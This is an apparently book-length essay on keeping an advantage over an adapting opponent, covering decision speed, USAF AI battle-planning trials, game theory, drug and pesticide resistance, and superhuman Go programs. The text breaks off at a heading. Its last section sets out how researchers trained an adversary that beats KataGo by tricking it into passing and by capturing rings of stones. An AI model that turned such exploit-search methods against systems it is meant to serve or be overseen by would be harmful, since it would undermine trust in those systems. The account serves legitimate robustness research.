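A commander who decides quickly may decide wrongly. Boyd's defenders reply that he never advised haste for its own sake, and INFORMS (2010) calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification of his work. The reply is fair to Boyd, but his theory doesn't settle when a commander should stop gathering information and act. Another hour of reconnaissance improves his picture of the enemy but also gives the enemy another hour to act. Whether to wait depends on how much he expects to learn and how quickly the situation is changing.

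An opponent with enough depth can also absorb a series of defeats. German forces outpaced both the French in 1940 and the Red Army in 1941, but the Soviets had more territory to give up and more divisions to raise. Boyd could answer that tempo is supposed to make the enemy collapse before his reserves matter, as it arguably did in France. A forecast of whether a tempo advantage will last therefore has to account for the size of those reserves.

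Patience can have the same effect. Robinson describes how China rotated its MiG units through Korea to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, and accepted the losses. Chinese pilots often lost to the Sabres, but within four years their air force grew from a small body of trainees in 1949 into a large force with jets. Sabre pilots could decide and act faster than MiG pilots in a fight, but that did not interrupt a training programme carried out over several years.

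Deciding quickly in battle also doesn't shorten the months needed to design and build equipment. Ukrainian crews facing Russia's jet drones could only partly make up for slow interceptors by deciding sooner. Acting faster matters most when the fight will end before new equipment could arrive.

### Battle plans from AI

The US Air Force has measured how much AI can speed up one part of the loop. In its 2025 DASH experiments in Las Vegas, officers and software drew up courses of action, such as ways to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft.

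In the second experiment, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the software was roughly 400 times faster, but that not all the plans were viable.

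The third experiment, in September, gave better results. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official air force account, reports these initial figures:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of complex scenario, which may partly explain why people did so badly. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. One participating officer described some of the AI's plans as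 "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

Even with a 97 per cent success rate, people still have to check the plans. If failures are independent, a batch of thirty plans has about a 60 per cent chance of containing at least one bad one. Checking, gathering information, passing on orders and flying to the target all take time. In the earlier illustration, cutting 18 minutes of planning from a six-hour reply leaves 5 hours and 42 minutes, which is still too slow for a situation that changes every four hours. The same saving would matter far more to a crew that had 20 minutes to stop a missile launcher from driving away.

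DASH 3 measured the speed and quality of plans, but not whether the side using them won more battles, lost fewer aircraft or confused its opponent. To find out, the air force would have to run repeated exercises, some with the software and some without, against a live opponent who could also change plans. It would also need exercises in which both sides had the software. If each saved the same 18 minutes, neither would gain a lead, and both might have less time to notice a bad plan.

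## Choosing a plan that works even when the opponent knows it

If a side can't decide faster than its opponent, it can look for a plan that the opponent gains nothing by discovering. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has an exact method for finding such a plan in a two-player *zero-sum game*, where whatever one player gains the other loses. Luttwak's choice between a good road and a bad one is a small example.

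### The two roads, solved

Suppose the defender can guard only one road, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are the value of each result to the attacker, so the defender wants them low.

| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 2 | 10 |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 6 | 0 |

The good road is better for the attacker than the bad road if both are guarded (2 against 0) or both are unguarded (10 against 6). But if he always takes the good road, the defender will guard it and he will get only 2. He then does better on the bad road, until the defender moves there and the good road becomes the better choice again.

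Either side can escape this cycle with a *mixed strategy*, which fixes the probability of each choice and leaves the choice itself to chance. Let p be the probability that the attacker takes the good road. He averages 2p + 6(1 − p) if the defender guards the good road, and 10p if the defender guards the bad one. He can make the defender's choice irrelevant by setting the two equal, which Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls the payoff-equating method:

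2p + 6(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 6/14 = 3/7

The attacker then averages 30/7, or about 4.29, whatever the defender does. The defender can do the same by guarding the good road with probability q:

2q + 10(1 − q) = 6q, so q = 10/14 = 5/7

Now the attacker averages 30/7 on either road. He has a plan that guarantees him an average of at least 30/7, and the defender has one that guarantees he averages no more, so 30/7 is the value of the game. Without using chance, the attacker could guarantee himself only 2, and the defender could guarantee only that he gets no more than 6.

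In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has such a value. His *minimax theorem* states that the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other can hold him to. Bellman (1957), in *The Theory of Games*, credits the French mathematician Émile Borel with starting on the theory earlier, and von Neumann with independently deriving its central result.

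Neither side gains by learning the other's probabilities. If a spy tells the defender that the attacker takes the good road three times in seven, the attacker still averages 30/7 whichever road the defender guards. But if the spy learns which road the attacker has picked each day, the defender can hold him to 2 on the good road and 0 on the bad one, an average of 6/7. The attacker can therefore publish his probabilities, but he has to keep each day's choice secret until it's too late for the defender to move.

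### What a cleverer opponent can still gain

A general of ordinary ability could carry out the defender's plan by drawing a ball from a bag of seven, five of them marked. A far more intelligent attacker would still average 30/7 against him, because both roads give the attacker the same average and the random draws have no pattern to learn.

Even with this plan, the defender loses 30/7 on average, which may be more than he can bear. The plan also doesn't punish mistakes, so an attacker who foolishly takes the good road every day still averages 30/7. To punish him, the defender would have to guard the good road every day, and the attacker could then switch to the bad road and collect 6.

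A stronger player can profit when the weaker one departs from equilibrium. A player's exploitability is how much less he averages against the best reply than he would with equilibrium play. An attacker who uses the two roads equally often averages 4 against a defender who always guards the good road, so his exploitability is about 0.29. An attacker who always takes the good road has an exploitability of 2.29.

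Von Neumann's theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the safe plan in a large game. Children can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so even a genius can only draw against them. Chess has an optimal plan too, but nobody has found it, so a player who calculates better can keep winning.

Finally, the stronger player may think of a move that the weaker one left out of the table. Suppose the attacker finds a forest track worth 7 to him whichever road the defender guards. The defender can follow his plan perfectly and still lose 7 every time.

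### Are Luttwak's paradoxes just equilibria?

Postrel objects that Luttwak's reversals can end in an equilibrium. In his Reason review, he argues that such equilibria "lurk unseen" behind many of the paradoxes, not only the two roads.

The two-road example supports Luttwak. In equilibrium the attacker takes the bad road 4/7 of the time, although it is worth less than the good road whether both are guarded or both are unguarded. Improving the good road makes him use it less, as Luttwak would expect. If it were worth 12 unguarded instead of 10, the defender would guard it 3/4 of the time, up from 5/7, and the attacker would take it only 3/8 of the time, down from 3/7. The attacker's average payoff would still rise from 4.29 to 4.5, so the improvement would not become a disadvantage.

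The criticism works less well for reversals that unfold over time. Bomber Command left Monica switched on because it didn't believe the Germans could home in on the signals, not because it was following a mixed strategy. When neutral states join against a winner, they add players to the game, and an army that outruns its supplies changes the payoffs as it advances. An equilibrium describes where two sides would end up if they knew the payoff table and it stayed the same. Luttwak is mostly interested in what happens before one side understands that the table has changed. Postrel called his own objections "quibbles" and expected the book to be influential.

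### Haywood's two battles

Oliver Haywood, an American colonel, was among the first to apply game theory to real battles. *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003) traces this work to 1950, when Haywood was a student at the Air War College. American doctrine told commanders to choose the most promising course based on what the enemy could do, rather than what they thought he intended to do. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) points out that this resembled von Neumann's advice, and uses two decisions from the Second World War to show what a commander risks by betting on the enemy's intentions.

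In early 1943 General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the south-west Pacific, knew that a Japanese convoy would sail from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea. It could pass north of the island of New Britain, where the weather was bad, or south, where it was clear. Either route took three days. Koudela, in *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, a Hungarian article on Haywood, reproduces his table of how many days Kenney could expect to bomb the convoy:

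| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney concentrates on the north | 2 | 2 |
| Kenney concentrates on the south | 1 | 3 |

Going north never exposes the Japanese to more days of bombing than going south, and it saves them two days if Kenney concentrates on the south. Kenney can work this out, so he should concentrate on the north. Neither side needs to choose at random, and either could have announced its plan without weakening its own position. Both sides did choose the north, and according to *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016), the Americans sank every troop transport and half the escorts.

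The table leaves out a new American bombing technique, which partly explains why the Japanese lost so heavily. Koudela notes that the Japanese didn't know about it and that a similar operation had succeeded two months earlier. They picked the better route, but a day of bombing now did far more damage than they had reason to expect. If they had known about the technique, they might have kept the convoy in port.

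The other decision came in August 1944, after American troops broke out of Normandy through a narrow gap near Avranches, between German forces and the sea. General Omar Bradley could use his spare divisions to reinforce the gap, send them east, or hold them in place for a day. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. The results are numbered from 1, the worst for Bradley, to 6, the best.

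| | Germans attack | Germans withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the gap | 2: the gap holds | 3: weak pressure on the retreat |
| Send divisions east | 1: the Germans cut the gap | 5: strong pressure on the retreat |
| Hold for a day | 6: the gap holds and Bradley surrounds the Germans | 4: moderate pressure on the retreat |

Holding beats reinforcing whatever the Germans do, so Bradley can rule out reinforcing. The remaining choices form a cycle like the two roads. If Bradley holds, the Germans should withdraw. If they withdraw, he should send his divisions east. But that would make a German attack worthwhile, and if the Germans attack, he should hold. Knowing the enemy's intentions would have helped either commander.

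In Koudela's account, both generals decided sensibly, but Hitler overruled Kluge and ordered the attack. The attack ended in disaster, and Kluge killed himself. Bradley seems to have profited from an opponent's error, but the result alone can't prove it, because if the ranks were true payoffs, the Germans would attack one time in six even in equilibrium.

Historians have since corrected the story. Itzhak Ravid's *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990) argues that facts revealed decades later bear on the core of Haywood's paper. Allied codebreaking, which stayed secret until the 1970s, is a problem for any such reconstruction, because a commander who has read the enemy's orders doesn't have to guess the enemy's plan. Mark Thompson's *World War II Battles Reconsidered* treats Bradley as a "second-mover" reacting to Hitler's attack, and a player who moves second doesn't need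 to choose at random. The tables still illustrate the theory well, but they are poor evidence that generals behave as it recommends.

Haywood thought mixed strategies would be difficult to use and might suit small military organisations best. A small unit makes many similar decisions, so it can expect results close to the average, unlike a general who risks his whole army once.

### Patrols chosen at random

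Guarding an airport is a repeated decision. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) defines a *security game* as one in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before choosing the best reply.

Suppose one dog team has to protect two terminals. A successful attack does 10 units of damage at the busy terminal and 5 at the quiet one, and no attack succeeds where the team is present. If the team divides its days equally, the attacker will choose the busy terminal and do 5 units of damage on average. If the team spends two-thirds of its days at the busy terminal, the average damage is 3.33 units whichever terminal he attacks. The team also has to choose its days at random. A fixed rota of busy, busy, quiet has the right proportions, but anyone who watches for a week can strike the busy terminal on the day the team is away and do 10 units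 of damage.

Los Angeles airport began using software called ARMOR in 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), written by the system's developers, reports that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly afterwards and that the police kept using it for ten years. Other systems followed for air marshals, the US Coast Guard, fare inspectors on the Los Angeles metro and wildlife rangers in Uganda, according to *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024).

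The seizures are only indirect evidence. Serious attacks on airports are too rare for their number to show whether ARMOR prevented any, and seizures can also rise because officers search more vehicles. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), field evaluation was a major open challenge before the metro project, where inspectors could run larger trials. Fare evasion is easier to study because it happens every day.

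### Where a weaker player can have the right counter

In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. Styles of play in a complicated game can also form cycles, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. When these cycles are common, a player may be able to beat a stronger opponent by finding the right counter, without becoming equally good overall.

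*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), a study from the AI company DeepMind, describes where cycles occur by comparing a game to a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. On this account, the top is widest at middling skill and narrow at both ends. Very strong players beat nearly everyone for much the same reasons, and very weak players lose to nearly everyone.

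Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so researchers studying eight board games had to sample them. For each game, they created about 1,000 artificial players by varying how far ahead a search program looked and its random choices, and added some that tried to lose. They worked out how each player did against every other, found the equilibrium mixture, and grouped the players in it as the first cluster. They then removed those players, solved the game again for the rest, and repeated this until none were left. A large cluster means that many styles counter one another and none can replace the rest.

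Eight of the nine games were Hex on a 3×3 board, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and a version of noughts and crosses in which completing a line loses. The ninth was the video game StarCraft II, represented by 900 players from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar program. In all nine, the clusters were largest in the middle and shrank towards the top, though some cycling remained among the strongest players of 3×3 Go.

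Most of these boards are much smaller than the standard 19×19 Go board. The StarCraft result is also less independent than the others, because AlphaStar's players learned by beating earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may partly reflect that training. They prove that full-sized Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the proof relies on players who identify themselves by where they put their stones and then win or resign by prior arrangement, which nobody does in real games.

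Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using a collection of over one billion online games. They grouped players by rating and found the most cycles between 1300 and 1700, where most of the players were, and fewer above and below. This agrees with the spinning top, but their method may exaggerate the narrowing at the ends. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the main site, and where they had no games between two rating groups, they used the result that the ratings predicted. Such predictions can't contain cycles, and they were likely needed most often at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players, so they could account for some of the narrowing. The study also treats everyone in a rating group as one player, which hides differences in style within the group.

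Some games have a different shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, each trying to outnumber the other on as many as possible. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the game's clusters kept growing with skill, because good players have to mix more and more arrangements to stay unpredictable. They found a similar pattern in a simplified form of poker. In chess and Go, by contrast, players take turns and can see the whole board, so an optimal player never needs to randomize.

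The two roads and the airport patrols are more like Blotto than chess, because one side commits without seeing the other's choice. Much of war is like this too, so a commander, however skilled, may still face opponents with a good counter. Even in Go, good counters become scarce only near perfect play. A program can beat every human champion and still be far enough from perfect play to have weaknesses that people can find.

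### When the table is wrong

Haywood's second battle shows how much the best plan can depend on payoffs that nobody knows. If we treat the ranks from 1 to 6 as real payoffs, Bradley should send his divisions east one time in three and otherwise hold. If surrounding the Germans is worth 20 instead of 6, he should send them east four times in five, because the Germans would hardly ever risk an attack. The order of the six results is the same either way, and a staff officer would struggle to say whether 6 or 20 was right.

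Cantwell found that the US Army still had no agreed method for assigning such values almost fifty years after Haywood's paper. He proposed a ten-step method, but it depends on the commander's own understanding of the situation. Lunde (2020), in *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, thinks simple games can help army planners but calls their usefulness an open question. A planner who can only rank the results can still look for a choice with a tolerable worst case. For example, Bradley could hold and be sure of at least moderate pressure on the retreat, regardless of the value he assigned to surrounding the army.

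Von Neumann's guarantee also applies only to two players with opposite interests. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. Any two can agree to take $150 each, and the third has no plan that protects him. In a nuclear crisis both sides can lose, so a government that assumes the enemy gains from its every loss may reject a compromise that would have suited both.

An opponent can also add a new option. When Russia began sending jet drones, Ukraine had to work out again how to divide its effort between interceptors, guns and fighter aircraft.

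## Preventing adaptation: what drug and pesticide resistance shows

Bacteria and insects also adapt to the drugs and poisons people use against them, without understanding or planning. A few individuals happen to carry a genetic change that lets them survive. They leave more descendants than the rest, and after enough generations most of the population carries the change. Bacteria and insects don't have to notice that anything has changed, so one of the four conditions for an advantage to erode doesn't apply to them. But they still need survivors, useful mutations and time, and doctors and farmers have sometimes managed to deprive them of one of these.

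### Running to stay in the same place

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published an analysis of how long about 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017) reports that he wanted to show that older groups were more likely to die out, but found that age made no difference. Of the 180 families of brachiopods (shelled sea animals) in his data that survived for at least 10 million years, only four survived for over 250 million, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*.

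If a group's chance of dying out never changes, the number of survivors shrinks by the same proportion in every million years. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, gives the formula:

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

N₀ is the number of groups at the start, t is the time in millions of years, and λ is the extinction rate. A fall from 180 families to four in 240 million years gives a λ of about 0.016. On average, half the remaining families died out every 44 million years, however long they had already lasted.

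Van Valen's explanation was the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A species' competitors, predators and parasites adapt as it does, so a long history of success doesn't make it any safer. *Red Queen dynamics* are this continual evolution of competing species, in which neither gains a lasting advantage over the other.

The hypothesis has not held up well as a general law of extinction. According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, extinction rates have varied enormously, most obviously in mass extinctions, and lions and hyenas have lived alongside each other for about 3 million years without either changing much. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues, in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, found that young species were consistently more likely to die out, especially those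 less than 4 million years old. Studies of other animals have found the opposite pattern or none. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled three interacting species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes.

Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that part of the idea still holds. In fossils of large mammals, they find that competition is related mainly to when a group stops spreading, and environmental change mainly to when it disappears. Their North American data fit this pattern well. But in their African data, from the Turkana Basin, the point when a group stops spreading is as closely related to the environment (a correlation of 0.90) as to competition (0.87), and both figures are based on only six periods.

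The evidence is better over short periods, particularly for parasites and their hosts. Solé cites experiments on a water flea and the bacterium that infects it. It is therefore reasonable to expect Red Queen dynamics when two species meet constantly and each affects the other's survival, but they don't guarantee that every advantage in nature wears off.

### Running for life or for dinner

The two sides of such a race may be under unequal pressure. In 1979 the biologists Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* that a strongly selected lineage may evolve faster than a weakly selected one. They called this the *life-dinner principle*, after a fable in which the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Losing the race ends the rabbit's chance to breed but not the fox's.

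How often predators and prey meet also matters. In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko contrast the life-dinner principle with a "rare-enemy principle". If few rabbits ever meet a fox, most slow rabbits will still breed, but every fox must still catch something.

A planner can infer that an opponent will be under more pressure to counter a measure that threatens his survival than one that only harms him. But that pressure doesn't guarantee he can counter it. An antibiotic puts bacteria under about as much pressure as possible, yet they all die if none of them has a suitable mutation.

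### How quickly resistance spreads

Resistance to a drug or pesticide often predates the drug or pesticide itself. In 1940, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford described a bacterial enzyme that destroyed penicillin, which had not yet come into general use. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948. Doctors began using methicillin against these strains in 1959, and British researchers reported staphylococci that resisted it in 1961.

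Insects have adapted just as quickly. Swedish researchers found DDT-resistant houseflies in 1946, soon after the insecticide became widely available. Resistance genes already had a frequency of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent in two species of moth before farmers planted any crops engineered to kill insects, according to *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance*.

When resistant individuals already exist, the response time is only the time they take to multiply. Suppose a drug kills all but 100 of 10 billion bacteria. The survivors would need about 27 doublings to restore the original number. At one doubling an hour, that would take just over a day.

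### The giant plate

For *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) built a dish that makes this process visible. It measured 120 by 60 centimetres and was filled with black jelly divided into bands. The outer bands contained no antibiotic. The next bands inward contained three times as much trimethoprim as ordinary *E. coli* could tolerate, and the dose then rose tenfold from band to band, reaching 3,000 times the tolerable dose in the middle. A softer layer on top let the bacteria swim.

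The bacteria spread through the drug-free bands, used up the food and stopped at the first dose. Eventually a mutant crossed into that band, and its descendants fanned out until they reached the next dose. In 10 days the bacteria had covered the whole plate, and samples from the middle tolerated 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestors. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days and their tolerance rose 100,000-fold.

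A second version of the experiment tested whether the bacteria needed the intermediate doses. When the drug-free band lay directly beside the band with the highest dose, the bacteria never spread into the highest-dose band. Some partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had seeped across the boundary, but they got no further. Adding one intermediate band let the bacteria through when its dose was moderate, but held them back when its dose was too strong. Each partly resistant mutant had to multiply before its descendants were numerous enough to produce the next mutation.

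The fittest bacteria didn't always lead the advance. Many mutations that gave resistance also slowed growth, and later mutations restored growth and sometimes added more resistance. Bacteria with these later mutations usually arose behind the front, where they were trapped because their relatives had already eaten the food. When Baym and colleagues moved three of them ahead of the front, the three grew at doses that the bacteria at the front couldn't survive.

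The obvious practical lesson of the second version is that an opponent can overcome a measure more easily if it first meets a weak form of it, although the plate's designers say it isn't a model of a patient. But bacteria can also adapt to high doses. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes researchers who repeatedly gave *E. coli* very strong doses for about five hours and let the survivors regrow. The bacteria became 1,000 to 10,000 times better at outlasting the treatment, which is different from being able to grow in the drug's presence. A strong dose prevents adaptation only if it leaves too few survivors to regrow the population.

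### Two barriers at once

Doctors can also deny bacteria a path by using two drugs together. Suppose an infection contains 10^10 cells, and one cell in 10^8 has a mutation that lets it resist a given drug. The expected number of cells that resist one drug is:

10^10 × 10^−8 = 100

If resistance to the second drug is equally rare and independent of resistance to the first, the expected number that resist both is:

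10^10 × 10^−8 × 10^−8 = 10^−6

Only about one infection in a million would contain a cell that could survive the combination. But among a million patients there would be about one such cell, and it may be enough to establish resistance if it spreads from person to person.

The second drug gives far less protection if the barriers aren't independent or if the doctor uses them in turn:

| How the patient receives the drugs | Expected cells that resist both |
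|---|---|
| Together, with independent resistance | 0.000001 |
| Together, but 1% of cells that resist the first also resist the second | 1 |
| The first alone, then the second after the survivors have regrown to 10^10 | 100 |

A small overlap in the second row makes the combination a million times less reliable. Bacteria have pumps that expel many different chemicals, so one mutation that speeds up a pump can make several drugs less effective. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* compared bacteria that had evolved on giant plates against three different antibiotics and found 22 genetic locations in common, including genes that control pumps and responses to stress. But *Experimental evolution under colistin selection increases colistin minimum inhibitory concentration* found that one laboratory strain became resistant to colistin, a drug of last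 resort, without any detectable change in its resistance to other drugs. Because the overlap varies, researchers have to test each combination.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance to several drugs at once. In 1959 Japanese researchers showed that dysentery bacteria could pass such resistance to other bacteria in a single piece of DNA. A cell that receives this DNA can survive two of those drugs together as easily as one.

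### HIV

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, shows the difference combined barriers can make. The first drug against it, zidovudine, went on sale in 1987. By 1989 researchers had found resistant virus in patients who had taken the drug for six months or more.

Suppose the virus infects 10^8 new cells a day, any particular mutation appears in one infection in 10^5, and one mutation is enough to defeat any one drug. These round figures are close to common estimates.

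| Drugs taken together | New viruses a day that resist all of them | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | under two minutes |
| Two | 0.01 | 100 days |
| Three | 0.0000001 | about 27,000 years |

Two drugs delay resistance by a few months, while adding a third prevents it for a lifetime. Doctors began prescribing three-drug combinations widely in 1996, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47 per cent between 1996 and 1997. Effective combinations also stop most new infections, so the virus has far fewer chances to mutate than is assumed in the table.

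Combinations of HIV drugs fail in the ways the bacterial example would suggest. Patients who had already taken zidovudine alone often carried virus that resisted it, so adding two new drugs left them with two effective drugs rather than three. Some HIV drugs are so similar that one mutation makes the virus resistant to all of them. Missed doses can also undo a combination because some drugs stay in the blood much longer than others, so a patient who stops taking all three may effectively be on one drug for a week or more. The virus also survives in dormant cells, so it returns in most patients who stop treatment.

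### Testing a drug before the bacteria meet it

Drug developers can test whether bacteria evolve resistance to a new antibiotic before any patient takes it. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* reviews ways of doing this, including giant plates on which bacteria can evolve for up to 60 days.

In 2025 Lejla Daruka, Csaba Pál and colleagues in Hungary reported such tests on 13 antibiotics, all recently introduced or still in development. They used four species of bacteria that cause serious hospital infections. Resistance strong enough to matter in patients generally appeared within 60 days, and bacteria in nature already carried some of the same mutations. As a group, the new drugs were no harder to resist than old ones, although some were harder for particular species to resist.

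A bad result in these tests is more informative than a good one. Bacteria seemed very unlikely to become resistant to vancomycin, which doctors began using in 1958, because they needed several changes at once. In the late 1980s, doctors found gut bacteria with a transferable set of genes that made all the changes together. A laboratory culture started from one strain couldn't have revealed this, because it contained no other bacteria that could supply the genes.

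### Leaving some insects alive

Farmers have slowed resistance by deliberately letting some pests survive. Bt crops carry genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that make them poisonous to certain insects. Farmers planted over a billion hectares of these crops between 1996 and 2019, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*. Many also had to plant a *refuge*, an area of ordinary plants where insects without resistance could survive.

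Refuges work best when resistance is rare and recessive. Recessive means that an insect survives on the crop only if it inherits a copy of the resistance gene from each parent. If 0.1 per cent of the gene copies in a population are resistant, about one insect in a million has two. With no refuge, the few survivors can mate only with one another, and all their offspring are resistant. If there is a refuge nearby, a survivor will almost certainly mate with one of the many ordinary insects there, and the crop will kill their offspring, which inherit only one copy each. *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins* explains that this requires plants with enough toxin to kill nearly all insects that have one copy.

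The strategy has delayed resistance without preventing it. Cases in which resistance made a Bt crop noticeably less effective rose from three in 2005 to 26 in 2020. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* reports that the 26 cases involved 11 pest species in seven countries. The strategy works less well when the plants contain too little toxin or when one copy of the resistance gene is enough for an insect to survive. Farmers also have a reason to cheat, because a farmer who plants a refuge loses some of his crop while the whole district benefits.

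The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, shows how much planting refuges can matter. Indian farmers planted few, and the insect was resistant to the first type of Bt cotton by about 2009. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, the cotton remained effective for a decade. The authorities then replaced the refuges with mass releases of sterile moths, so any resistant survivor had little chance of finding a fertile mate. In 2018 the United States declared its cotton-growing areas free of the pest.

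### Smallpox

People had vaccinated against smallpox since 1796, and no strain that could escape the vaccine ever became established. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, when the disease was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

Time alone doesn't guarantee adaptation. The smallpox virus had enormous numbers and nearly two centuries in which to adapt to the vaccine, but it didn't. It mutated slowly, and the vaccine trained the immune system to attack many parts of it at once, much like a combination of drugs. The virus also infected only humans, nearly always caused a visible rash and didn't linger in people who had recovered, so health workers could find each patient and vaccinate everyone nearby before the infection spread.

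The campaign against malaria had none of these benefits. It began in 1955 and relied heavily on spraying DDT. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT in many places, and in 1969 the organisation gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal. Resistance was one reason, along with cost and weak health services.

### Where human opponents differ

Bacteria can pass on resistance by exchanging DNA, but people can copy a countermeasure from a drawing or a rumour, as insurgents did with bomb designs. Unlike bacteria, people can also prepare for a measure that doesn't exist yet. The United States, for example, put multiple warheads on its missiles to overcome Soviet defences that never came.

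Foresight weakens combined barriers most. On the giant plate, each step had to bring a benefit before the next could happen. A burglar can prepare for weeks without any benefit, then arrive with tools for the lock, the alarm and the safe. If one burglar in a hundred can defeat each barrier, the share who can defeat all three is higher than one in a million, because burglars with one of these skills tend to have the others, and a bribed guard may open everything. Multiplying small probabilities to show that people couldn't answer several attacks at once, including attacks by an AI, is doubtful for the same reason.

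Unlike smallpox, a human opponent threatened with elimination can look for allies, but he can also negotiate and accept terms. A government that would fight to the end to avoid destruction may give up a province or a weapons programme in exchange for survival, and then it has much less reason to look for a countermeasure.

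## Testing superhuman game programs against people who study them

Games show more clearly than wars what adaptation can do against a stronger opponent, because the rules stay the same and researchers can count the results. Programs now beat the best people in ordinary play at chess, Go, poker and some video games. Such a program may still be highly exploitable, but someone has to search for the best reply to its way of playing to find out.

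The most thorough search so far concerns KataGo, a free Go program that the American programmer David Wu released in 2019. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A connected group of stones comes off the board once the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

### A program trained to beat one opponent

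Given a board position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then tries out possible continuations, and KataGo generally plays better with more search steps per move. It learned mainly by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it began to win, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

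The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that computers use, and won 99.9 per cent of its games. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and this time the adversary found a flaw in how KataGo evaluates the board. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

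With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion steps on each of five positions from lost games, all of which it could still have won from, and it chose a losing move every time.

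The adversary is otherwise a poor player and ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. According to the spinning-top study, such cycles should be rare near the top of the game, so either they are more common there than the study suggests or KataGo is further from perfect play than its record suggests.

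By the researchers' two estimates, training the adversary took between 10 and 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. People had been playing and studying KataGo for about three years by then, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness.

### From the adversary to a person

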